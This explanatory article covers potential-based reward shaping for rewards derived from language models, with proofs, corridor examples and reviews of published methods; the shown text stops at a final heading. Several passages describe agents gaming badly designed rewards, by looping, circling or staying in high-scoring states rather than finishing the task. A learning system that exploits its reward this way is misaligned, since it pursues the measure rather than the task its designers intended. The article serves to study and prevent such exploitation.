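# Converting language-derived rewards into potential-based advice that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

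## Rewards, shaping and the potential-based guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to those that define the task, so that the agent has some guidance long before it first succeeds. For most of the field's history, these extra rewards came from a programmer's knowledge of the task. They can now also come from a language model, which reads a description of the task and of the agent's situation and returns a number, such as an estimate of how much of the task is done. These numbers are easy to get and often informative, but they are sometimes wrong, and an agent that receives them as reward may learn to maximize them and neglect the task.

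One form of extra reward avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can assign any number to each state of the world and reward the agent for changes in that number without altering the best behaviour for the original task. The number is called the potential, and the method is called potential-based reward shaping. A language model's score of a state can therefore serve as a potential. However, the guarantee has precise conditions, and practitioners often break two of them.

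### Agents, returns and optimal policies

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state s, such as a position on a map, and picks an action a. Fixed probabilities, called the transition dynamics, govern which state s' comes next. The agent receives a reward R(s, a, s') for each move. In many hard tasks, this reward is 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

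The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along its path with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The value V(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and Q* denotes the Q-values under such a policy. The optimal policies are those that pick an action with the highest Q* in every state, and there may be several because actions can tie.

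Some tasks go on forever, while others come in episodes that end when the agent reaches a terminal state or a time limit.

### Hints and parts of the task

The base reward is the reward that defines the task. A language-derived reward is any number computed from language, and it can play two different roles.

Suppose someone trains a household robot to fetch a key and tells it that the key is usually in the kitchen. This is a hint, so if the key turns out to be in the hall, the robot should learn to go there instead. Now suppose the person tells it to keep out of the kitchen because the floor is wet. That instruction is a norm, which means it is part of the task, and a robot that learns to cut through the kitchen because that way is quicker has got the task wrong.

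*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes potential-based shaping as a way to add structure that the agent can exploit without changing the problem that the reward defines. Anyone who applies it to a language-derived reward has therefore already decided that the base reward defines the task and that the language is only advice. No theorem can settle that choice. In what follows, we treat the language as advice.

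### Why adding the bonus goes wrong

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with three places in a row: A, B and the goal. It starts in A, from which it can step to B. From B it can step back to A or on to the goal, where the episode ends. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ = 0.9. The best plan is to go straight to the goal in two steps. The reward arrives on the second step, so it is discounted once and the return is 0.9.

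A language model now rates B as a promising place, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each entry to B. Finishing earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. But the agent can also step to B, back to A, to B again, and so on for ever. It then collects 0.5 on every other step, which comes to

0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63.

The advice was sound, since B really is on the way to the goal. Yet the optimal policy is now never to arrive.

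Looping beats finishing only when the bonus exceeds (1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.21 in this corridor, so a bonus below that would have done no harm here. But keeping bonuses small is an unreliable fix, because the threshold falls as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 it is only 0.02.

The problem is old. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Shaping*, another set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), gives the example of a soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball. The robot may vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never try to score.

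Language models make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, accumulated a high reward and solved the task about 5% of the time.

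Plain addition can work. On that same task, the model's first-attempt reward functions raised the average success rate over ten runs from 2.3% to 58.3%, though results varied enormously between runs. On a task that required getting past lava, they lowered it from 64.4% to 38.2%. A designer who simply adds the rewards cannot be sure beforehand whether they will help or hurt.

### Paying for changes in potential

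The looping agent keeps gaining reward because it is rewarded for entering B and not penalized for leaving. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) attributes the early failures in general to this problem. Wherever one area of the state space carried a reward and leaving it carried no penalty, the agent could gain more by visiting that area many times. The solution is to penalize the agent for leaving.

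Give each state s a potential Φ(s), and let the shaping reward, the quantity that the agent actually receives on top of the base reward, be

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In the corridor, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Entering B now gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and stepping back to A gives 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The table lists the total reward for each move and the return from A under the three schemes.

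| | Base reward only | Bonus of 0.5 for entering B | Potential Φ(B) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Move B to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Move B to goal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return from looping for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Return from finishing | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

One turn of the loop nets 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Finishing earns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without shaping. The agent still gets an immediate signal that B is better than A, which was the point of the advice, but it cannot accumulate reward by repeating the loop.

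### The theorem and its proof

The corridor is an example of a general property called policy invariance. If Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ is less than 1, then a policy is optimal under the base reward plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s) if and only if it is optimal under the base reward alone.

The quickest proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, present it this way. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel against the move after that, and so on down the line, until only the two ends are left:

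Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

If the task never ends, the first term goes to zero, because γᵀ shrinks to zero and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the shift cannot change which policy is optimal.

The argument works path by path, so chance in the transitions makes no difference to it. It also works from every state, which gives a pair of identities:

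V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. Klassen reaches the optimal versions of these by another route. The Bellman equation expresses Q*(s, a) as the expected reward of one move plus γ times the best Q-value in the state that follows. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, rearrange, and the result is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Either way, in each state the same number comes off the Q-value of every action, so the ranking of the actions stays put.

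The identities hold for any policy, not just optimal ones, so the theorem is stronger than its usual statement. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies by return and the gaps between them. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the base reward. Percentages are not preserved, because shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. A policy with 95% of the maximum shaped return may therefore have a very different percentage of the maximum base return. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) make the same observation about near-optimal policies and trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975, well before it was used in reinforcement learning.

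When γ = 1, discounting no longer shrinks the leftover term to zero, so further conditions are needed. Klassen's statement requires an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which gives no further reward. Every policy must reach this state with probability 1, and the state's potential must be zero.

The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. This makes the construction attractive for scores from a language model, whose errors are hard to predict. A bad score can slow the agent's learning, but it cannot change which policies are optimal.

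### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, for every added reward that is not a difference of potentials, there are some transition dynamics and some base reward under which the optimal policy changes. People sometimes summarise this as the claim that only potential-based rewards are safe, which overstates the result because those dynamics need not be those of the task at hand. They write in the abstract that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the decision process. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless, but that is not an added reward.)

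If an added reward F never changes the set of optimal policies in any environment, it must leave that set unchanged in an environment where the agent can move from any state to any other and the base reward is zero everywhere. All policies tie there, so they must still tie once F is added. The discounted total of F from a state s, written C(s), is therefore the same along every route. Moving from s to s' and carrying on from there gives C(s) = F(s, a, s') + γC(s'). Hence F(s, a, s') = C(s) − γC(s'), which is the potential-based form with Φ = −C.

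A bonus that is not a difference of potentials can leave the optimal policy unchanged in one environment and change it in another. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for entering B is not a difference of potentials, but it is harmless because it is below the threshold of 0.21. Looping between A and B earns 0.53, while finishing earns 1. But if the door from B to the goal opened only one time in twenty, and a failed attempt left the agent in B without a new bonus, trying the door until it opened would be worth about 0.34 from B, while looping would be worth 0.47. The same bonus would then change the optimal policy.

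A designer seems to need quite a lot of knowledge about the environment before other forms of shaping become safe. The 1999 proof assumes complete ignorance, so that any state might lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues object that designers usually know more. Someone who builds a grid world, for example, knows that the agent cannot teleport, and may be unsure only about where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that bounded potentials remain the only safe additions even with such knowledge, provided that the set of possible moves has what they call distinguishing actions, meaning that whenever a state can lead to two different successors, there are two different actions that can lead to them.

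If the environment is fully known, many reward changes besides potential shaping preserve the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all such changes for one fixed environment. Roughly, one may pick any function of the state as the new optimal values, then set the rewards so that the optimal actions attain those values and all other actions fall short. This requires knowing the optimal actions in advance, and a designer who knew them would not need shaping. For someone adding language-derived rewards to a task that nobody has yet solved, the potential-based form is the one with a guarantee.

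### When the episode ends

In the proof, γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes because the path is infinite. Most training uses episodes, however, and when an episode stops after T steps, the term remains. It depends on the agent's final state, which depends on the agent's actions, so it can change the optimal policy.

Grześ gives a counterexample with two terminal states. The reward is 0 for entering g₁ and 100 for entering g₂, so the agent should go to g₂. The potentials are 1,000 for g₁, 10 for g₂ and 0 for the state before them. Shaping changes the rewards to 1,000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂. Entering g₁ then gives the higher reward for every discount factor γ above 10/99, which includes any value likely to be used.

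His remedy is to set Φ(s_T) = 0 for whichever state the episode ends in. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in any episode where the agent passes through it and continues. His earlier suggestion, to cancel the shaping reward on the last move, does not work because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier.

This error is easy to make with language models. A model that scores progress from 0 to 100 will naturally give 100 to the finished task, whose correct potential is 0. With that potential at 0, the agent loses its accumulated credit when it succeeds. It would lose the same credit if it ended the episode in any other way from the same preceding state, so success keeps its full advantage over failure. A positive potential on the goal only adds a reward for getting there if there is a single goal and no other way for the episode to end, but it does damage when there are several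 endings.

A time limit can make an episode end in any of several states, even if the designer did not intend this. Suppose the corridor episode stops after three moves and Φ(B) = 5. An agent that goes to B, back to A and again to B ends the episode in B and keeps 0.9³ × 5 = 3.65, compared with 0.9 for finishing. Müller and Kudenko therefore extend the zero-potential rule to the state where a time limit ends the episode.

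Setting the potential to zero at a time limit suits a learner whose return ends there. Many algorithms instead add an estimate of the value of the state where the episode was cut off. When that estimate is learned from shaped rewards, it is already lower by Φ(s_T), because V' = V − Φ, and this cancels the Φ(s_T) term that shaping leaves in the return. The potential should then keep its ordinary value at the cut, since setting it to zero would introduce the error that the rule is meant to prevent.

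Even specialists have missed the condition that the potential must be zero in terminal states. Müller and Kudenko point to a method by Sun and colleagues that adds the same constant c to every reward to make the agent more or less optimistic about what it has not tried. This is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), which is not zero in terminal states. If 0.2 is added to every reward in the corridor, walking back and forth for ever earns 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is more than the 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.18 = 1.28 earned by finishing.

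### The missing discount

The other common mistake is to omit γ and use Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. Parr notes in his slides that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount, and Wang and colleagues say that their generated rewards do not enforce it and have no guarantee.

Dropping the γ is tempting because the correct formula can penalize an agent for staying still or even for making a little progress. An agent that stays in a state s receives (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is a small penalty whenever the potential is positive. Müller and Kudenko calculate that an improvement in potential smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ also earns a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50 on a scale of 100, this includes an improvement of half a point. Without the γ, the reward simply measures progress, and is positive when the potential rises and negative when it falls.

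Unfortunately the small charge was holding the whole thing together. Since Φ(s') − Φ(s) equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s) plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'), the return contains everything that it should and also

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁).

This gives the agent a reward at every step proportional to the potential of the state it has just reached, so the agent is rewarded for staying where the potential is high.

Whether omitting the discount matters depends on the scale of the potential. With Φ(B) = 0.5, looping earns 0.26 and finishing earns 0.95, so finishing is still better. With Φ(B) = 5, looping earns 2.63 and finishing earns 1.4. A difference of scores without the discount amounts to a bonus for visiting highly rated states. For B, that bonus is (1 − γ)Φ(B) = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is why these figures match those from the naive bonus. The problem is worse if the agent can also stand still. Once in B, it receives 0 for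 staying and 1 − 5 = −4 for stepping to the goal, so it stays. Any potential for B above 1, the reward for the goal, is enough to keep it there, and scores out of 10 or 100 are well above that.

The error does not become negligible as the discount γ approaches 1. The factor 1 − γ shrinks, but the sum it multiplies grows at the same rate, so an agent that stays forever in a state of potential φ collects φ in total whatever the discount. The two formulas coincide only when γ is exactly 1. With γ in its proper place, the scale of the potential does not affect which policies are optimal.

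### What the guarantee does not cover

A good deal can still go wrong even when the designer has done everything correctly, so that the potential is a fixed function of the state, it is zero wherever an episode truly ends, and the discount is in place. Potentials that change during training need a separate argument.

Potential-based shaping does not guarantee that the agent will learn faster. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that run Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after each move. One agent receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every initial estimate for state s. Given the same experiences, both always make identical corrections. They also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between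 Q-values, as nearly all learners do. Shaping is therefore equivalent to choosing the initial estimates. If these are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal, whereas estimates that are too high keep that time polynomial in a deterministic environment.

Even the best state-based potential may fail to make learning fast. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function V* as the potential. Optimal actions then receive a shaped reward of exactly zero and all others receive less, so the agent has very little to learn. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid that the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle. When they all started at 1 or all at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training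 steps, because the starting values did not fit the scale of the rewards.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that using V* as the potential requires having already solved the task. The theorem holds for every bounded potential, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. A language model is appealing here because it may supply a rough substitute for V* from general knowledge, though the quality of that substitute has to be tested empirically.

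The guarantee also concerns optimal policies, but training may stop before the agent finds one. By Wiewiora's result, the Q-values of an agent that stops early depend partly on experience and partly on their initial values, which include Φ, so a misleading potential may still mislead the agent. Parr tells his students that a terrible potential does limited damage because the optimal policy does not change. That is true, but it helps only if training can continue until the damage wears off. Skalse and colleagues note that the algorithms in use often have no guarantee of finding a globally optimal policy, and suggest that it may therefore be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies. Potential-based shaping does preserve this order, but that does not ensure that the agent will find a better policy.

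When several policies are optimal, the theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the whole set unchanged. Suppose that two corridors of equal length lead to the goal and the language model rates the left one higher. Both routes remain optimal. The agent will probably explore the left corridor first and may well settle on it, but settling on the right one would be equally consistent with the theorem. If the designer prefers one corridor, the base reward does not express that preference and the shaping will not enforce it.

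The largest gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't cover the base reward itself. Policy invariance preserves whatever is optimal under the base reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the designer has attached the reward of 1 to the wrong door, a correctly shaped agent will learn to go to that door, perhaps sooner than it would have without shaping. A language model may even have given the right door a higher score, but converting its scores into a potential removes all their influence on what is optimal, including the influence that would have corrected the behaviour. This is desirable when the language is a hint, but when it is a norm, such as the instruction to keep out of the wet kitchen, the conversion prevents the instruction from changing which policy is optimal.

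## Language-model progress estimates used as potentials

A language model produces text, so a designer who wants a potential from it must choose what to ask and how to convert the answers into numbers. Researchers have trained or prompted models to judge whether an agent's actions fit an instruction, to rank pairs of situations or pictures, and to write programs that measure progress.

If the construction meets the theorem's conditions, a language model that estimates progress poorly should slow learning but leave the optimal policy unchanged. Several published methods fail at least one of these conditions, and one has no base reward, so it has no original optimal policy to preserve.

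### Matching actions to an instruction

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) describes an early design that predates today's large language models. It trains agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character crosses rooms full of ladders, ropes and skulls. The agent receives an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left", and a small neural network called LEARN estimates whether the agent is following it.

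LEARN never sees the screen. Its input is the instruction and a list of 18 frequencies, one for each joystick action, giving the share of time steps on which the agent has chosen that action. To train it, Goyal and colleagues cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to write instructions for them. After discarding the useless ones, they had 6,870. Actions paired with their own description served as positive examples. For negative examples, they paired the actions with the description of another clip, or a description with random frequencies. The trained network returns a probability p_R that the actions and the instruction are related and a probability p_U that they are not. The potential is

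φ = p_R − p_U,

which runs from −1 to 1. The shaping reward is γ times the new φ minus the old φ, all multiplied by a weight λ, so the discount is where it should be.

However, φ depends on everything the agent has done since the episode began, not just on the current state, so two visits to the top of the same ladder can have different potentials. In their supplement, Goyal and colleagues deal with this by adding a count of each action taken so far to the state. In the enlarged problem, φ depends on the state alone, and any policy that was optimal before is still optimal.

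Along any single path the shaping rewards still cancel, whatever the potential depends on, so the ranking of policies by their return from the start doesn't change, provided the potential is handled correctly at the end of the episode. But without the counts in the state, the identity Q' = Q − Φ fails. A learner that sees only the screen lumps together visits with different histories. Suppose it usually presses "down" at the ladder after a run of "down" presses, when φ is high. It then subtracts more from its estimate for "down" than from its estimate for "left", which can change the ranking of the two actions. The state-by-state guarantee therefore holds only if the state includes the history.

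The supplement does not discuss the end of an episode. If φ keeps its ordinary value there, the return includes a leftover term, λγᵀφ. This term is positive for an agent that dies while its actions match the instruction, and it may be negative for one that reaches the goal by other means. It differs by at most 2λγᵀ between two such endings at the same step, so with λ below one half, success would still earn a higher return than failure at that step. Goyal and colleagues tuned λ on the other tasks. If they had set φ to zero at the end, the choice of λ would not have affected which policies are optimal.

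The experiments covered 15 tasks, each with a base reward of 1 for getting from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Workers wrote three instructions per task, and every agent trained for 500,000 steps. Agents given only the base reward completed 903 episodes on average. Agents that also received the language-based reward completed 1,529, and reached 903 after about 358,000 steps. They learned significantly faster in 11 tasks and more slowly in one, with no clear difference in the other three. Their final policies were significantly better in 8 tasks and not significantly different in the other 7.

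The task on which language slowed the agent had instructions such as "Jump once then down". LEARN had trouble with the word "jump", perhaps because players usually jump while moving left or right and people describe all these actions the same way. In another task, one worker described going left under the skulls but forgot to mention the ladder that came next. With that instruction, the language-derived reward tended to fall when the agent pressed "down". Learning sped up significantly with the two fuller descriptions but not with this one.

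Poor advice therefore slowed learning. Goyal and colleagues compared their agents only with agents that had no language, and did not try adding p_R − p_U directly. The gain shows that instructions help, but the experiment did not test the effect of the potential form.

The design also has two limits that no theorem can remove. LEARN cannot use the instruction "avoid the skulls" because it has no information about where the skulls are. After 1,000 steps, one more action shifts any action's frequency by at most a thousandth, so φ barely changes and the agent gets little guidance late in a long episode.

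### From comparisons to scores

A large language model can take a description of the whole situation, so its judgement need not rest on action counts. In a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, summarised by Müller and Kudenko (2026) in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the approach that worked best was to ask the model which of two situations is better and train a reward model on the answers. The comparison also found that asking the model directly for a score misses too much in complex environments.

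The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each state s a score u(s), and suppose that the probability of preferring state b to state a is

P(b over a) = e^u(b) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(b) − u(a))).

A neural network computes u, and training adjusts it to fit these probabilities to the recorded answers. If the language model picks b in a fraction c of repeated queries, the best-fitting difference u(b) − u(a) for that pair is ln(c/(1 − c)). This is 0 when the answers split evenly, 0.41 when 60% favour b and 2.2 when 90% do.

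Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, built a reward on this property. They showed a language model pairs of consecutive states from small grid worlds and simulated robots, asked which was closer to the goal, fitted the scores, and rewarded each move by

u(s') − u(s).

When the model's answers are random, neighbouring states get equal scores and a move between them receives no reward, which is sensible because the answers carry no information. This does not protect against a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

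Lin and colleagues call this a potential-based shaping function. The formula confirms Müller and Kudenko's objection that the function departs from the required form and can therefore lead to suboptimal policies.

Lin and colleagues define their problem with a discount but leave it out of the shaping reward, so the agent gains by staying where the scores are high. They wanted a move between two equally scored states to earn zero, but with the discount it would not.

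The larger departure is that there is no base reward. Lin and colleagues wanted a method that works without one, so their agent receives only the difference of scores and, in most experiments, a constant penalty for each step. If we drop the penalty, restore the discount and set the score to zero at the end of the episode, every policy earns exactly −u(s₀), so all policies are optimal and the agent has nothing to aim for. The difference of scores can define a task for their agents only because it is not policy-invariant, and that task is whatever the scores happen to favour.

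One can read the step penalty as a base reward for finishing quickly. In the grid worlds, where reaching the goal ends the episode, that is the right task, and a properly discounted difference of scores would be legitimate shaping for it. This reading fails for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling, because falling ends the episode and is therefore the quickest way to stop the penalty.

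In a workshop paper, *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) report that agents exploit both the raw score and the difference of scores unless a step penalty counteracts this. A policy-invariant shaping reward would not have needed the penalty.

The scores would still work well as a potential for a task with its own base reward. Lin and colleagues measured their accuracy in the three grid worlds, where GPT-4 ranked 98% to 100% of pairs correctly and Llama-3 70B ranked 89% to 93% correctly. Mixtral ranked 60% to 76% correctly and Llama-3 8B 54% to 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

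The fitted scores were often more accurate than the answers they were trained on. In the simplest grid world, Mixtral's rankings were 76% correct, while the scores trained on them were 89% correct. One smooth function has to fit thousands of answers, so isolated errors partly cancel. But in the two grid worlds with locked doors, agents trained on single answers from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B still failed to learn the task.

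Querying a language model several times about the same pair helps correct random errors. In the workshop paper, Lin and colleagues corrupted correct rankings until only 60% were right and simulated up to ten queries per pair. With enough queries, the average return rose from zero to almost the best possible. However, these errors were random, and a real model may make the same mistake about a locked door on all ten queries. With real answers from Mixtral, five queries per pair still led to faster learning than one in the four environments they tried.

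### Progress as a program

A language model can also write the potential function as code. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o for simulated robot arms in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, and call their method PRM4RL. The prompt describes the simulator in the style of a Python class, including the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, and then states the task.

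In a single reply, GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks such as "grasp object". It writes one function that works out from the state which subtask the robot has reached, and another that measures progress within that subtask from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s) is the number of completed subtasks plus the progress in the current one, so a robot halfway through its third subtask should have a potential of 2.5. The reward for a move is

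γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + a bonus if s' meets the success condition.

This is the form the theorem requires, with the success bonus as the base reward. The language model is not used in scoring after that one reply, and Φ is ordinary code that always returns the same number for the same state. The method relies on strong assumptions, namely that the simulator exposes exact coordinates and reports success, and that someone writes the description. The formula also has no special case for the end of an episode.

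Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on two collections of robot tasks, Meta-World and ManiSkill. On two of the harder tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL succeeded nearly always, while the methods they compared it with succeeded less than 15% of the time. Some of this improvement comes from also giving the robot an encoding of the current subtask's name, since it learned more slowly without this.

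The most useful result here is an ablation in which Zhang and colleagues kept the progress function and the subtask names but gave the agent the progress score itself as reward. The success rate rose at first and then declined while the reward per episode kept rising, because the agent had found behavior that earned more reward than finishing the task.

The example function in the paper's appendix, which GPT-4o wrote for a task of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, shows how this might happen. When the task is complete, the code sets total progress to 1, which is less than the robot had already reached in earlier subtasks. If the robot has carried the object 20 cm and holds it 8 cm from the goal, just outside the 7 cm that counts as success, its progress is 2.6. An agent that received this number as its reward at every step could earn more by stopping there than by finishing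 the task.

The function has other faults:

- During the approach, it divides the distance between gripper and object by the distance between gripper and the object's starting place. Until the object moves, these are the same, so progress stays at 0 however close the gripper gets.
- During the grasp, it measures the height of the gripper and ignores the object. A gripper 30 cm above the object scores about 1.7, while one positioned to grasp it scores about 1.1.
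- Once the object is off the table, it divides the distance to the goal by the distance the object has moved. An object lifted 2 cm with 20 cm still to go gives a total of −7, and a smaller lift gives a lower number still, without limit.

This function would do serious harm as a direct reward, but much less as a potential. The theorem requires a bounded potential, and this function is unbounded, but one line of code could clip its values. The clipped function would leave the optimal policies unchanged, though it would still guide the robot very badly. Given the success rates that Zhang and colleagues report, the functions used to train their robots were presumably better.

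They also restate Wiewiora's equivalence as a theorem on "convergence efficiency" and use it to explain why their method learns faster. The theorem doesn't show that learning will be faster, because starting from Φ helps only if Φ resembles the true values, and this has to be established in each case. The theorem also concerns learners that keep a table of values, while the robots used neural networks.

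This potential can also produce a large penalty for standing still. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.8 in some runs. At a progress of 3, the robot then loses 0.6 for staying put, and it must advance by more than three quarters of a subtask in a single step to earn a positive shaping reward.

### Comparing pictures

Müller and Kudenko developed VLM-PBRS to obtain a potential without needing coordinates or a written description of each state. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The designer supplies a goal of a few words, such as "Open a drawer", and the environment supplies a base reward and camera images.

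The agent first explores for 10,000 steps. Then, every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images and asks the vision-language model in which image the goal is better achieved. The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ, then answers 0 for the first, 1 for the second or −1 for no difference. A separate network fits Bradley-Terry scores u to these answers, and the potential is

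Φ(s) = 0 if s is terminal, and 0.9 × sigmoid(u(s)) otherwise,

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This keeps the potential bounded. The factor of 0.9 keeps it below the goal reward of 1, so a move into a goal state that ends the episode still earns at least 0.1. The network goes on learning from new answers, so this potential changes during training, and its guarantee depends on how the program handles the change.

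Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the answers equally well. But after the sigmoid, that shift would push nearly every potential up to 0.9, leaving almost no differences in potential to guide the agent.

Müller and Kudenko used small models that run on a single graphics card: Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World, and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion for the more cluttered scenes of Franka Kitchen. To check the models' answers, they took 100 images per task from successful runs and had them compare all 10,000 ordered pairs. Always choosing the image in the same position would be right 49.5% of the time, because neither image is better when an image is paired with itself.

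| Task | Correct preferences | Answers choosing the second image | Learning compared with base reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 59.4% | 81% | Faster |
| Window-open | 54.7% | 94% | Faster |
| Drawer-open | 47.7% | 93% | Slightly better |
| Door-open | 48.5% | 89% | Slightly better |
| Microwave | 75.3% | 40% | Faster |
| Top-burner | 70.2% | 41% | Faster |
| Light-switch | 60.4% | 56% | Faster |

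Ovis2 labelled the window task poorly, choosing the second image 94% of the time regardless of the images, but the resulting potential still sped up learning. Training pairs come in random order, so the bias favours each state equally often and largely cancels in the fitted scores. The useful information comes from the 639 times Ovis2 chose the first image. The published counts imply that it was right in more than 80% of those cases.

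To test the effect of using the learned model's output as a potential, Müller and Kudenko compared their method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns the same kind of model from image comparisons but uses its output directly as reward. RL-VLM-F was designed for tasks without a base reward, so they added the base reward to it to make the comparison fair. Both methods used the same prompts and the same settings for the learned model.

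Potential-based shaping and direct addition did about equally well on the window and microwave tasks. On the button, burner and light switch tasks, direct addition interfered with learning, and some agents settled on suboptimal policies. On the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, the potential-based agents still did slightly better than agents trained on the base reward alone, while agents trained with direct addition could do worse. This comparison is the cleanest evidence so far that the conversion is worth making, because it changes little besides how the model's output enters the reward. It does not show that direct addition with a smaller, carefully tuned weight would also have failed.

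On the button task, VLM-PBRS even beat a reward written by human experts. That reward was not potential-based either, and could lead to a suboptimal policy.

### When every label is wrong

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the true positions and gave wrong labels at a chosen rate. They ran the door task 20 times for each setting. More accurate labels led to faster learning. Even when every label was wrong, so that the potential was highest where the agent was furthest from success, the agent still learned the task. Early in training it did worse than an agent given only the base reward, but later it did better.

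Policy invariance leads one to expect this recovery, given enough exploration. The agent earns 1 for every step on which the door is in its goal position, up to a discounted return of about 99 over a 500-step episode, while the potential never exceeds 0.9. Once the agent has happened to open the door a few times, the base reward far outweighs the bad advice.

Müller and Kudenko suggest that systematically wrong advice may beat no advice because it makes exploration more efficient, even when it points the wrong way. Wiewiora's equivalence gives a possible mechanism. Even the inverted potential is positive everywhere, so it acts like initial value estimates above zero. When the agent visits a place and finds no reward, its estimate for that place falls relative to those for places it has not tried, so it moves on. An agent with only the base reward starts with estimates near zero and finds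 zero reward everywhere, so it has no such reason to move. This explanation is plausible but unproven for agents that use neural networks, as these do.

Some of the advantage over the base reward may also come from how much past experience the agents stored, rather than from shaping. The agents learn from this stored experience, which was limited to 200,000 steps for the methods with a vision-language model and 1,000,000 for the base reward alone. Training lasted 1,000,000 steps, so the agents with the base reward alone never discarded anything. By the end, a recent success made up five times as large a share of the smaller store, so the agent would replay it correspondingly more often.

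The drawer and door results with real labels fit either explanation, since those labels were no better than chance and the agents still improved slightly. A run with a constant potential and the same store as the base-reward agents would help distinguish the two explanations. The comparison with RL-VLM-F does not have this problem, because both methods used the smaller store.

### Milestones and elapsed time

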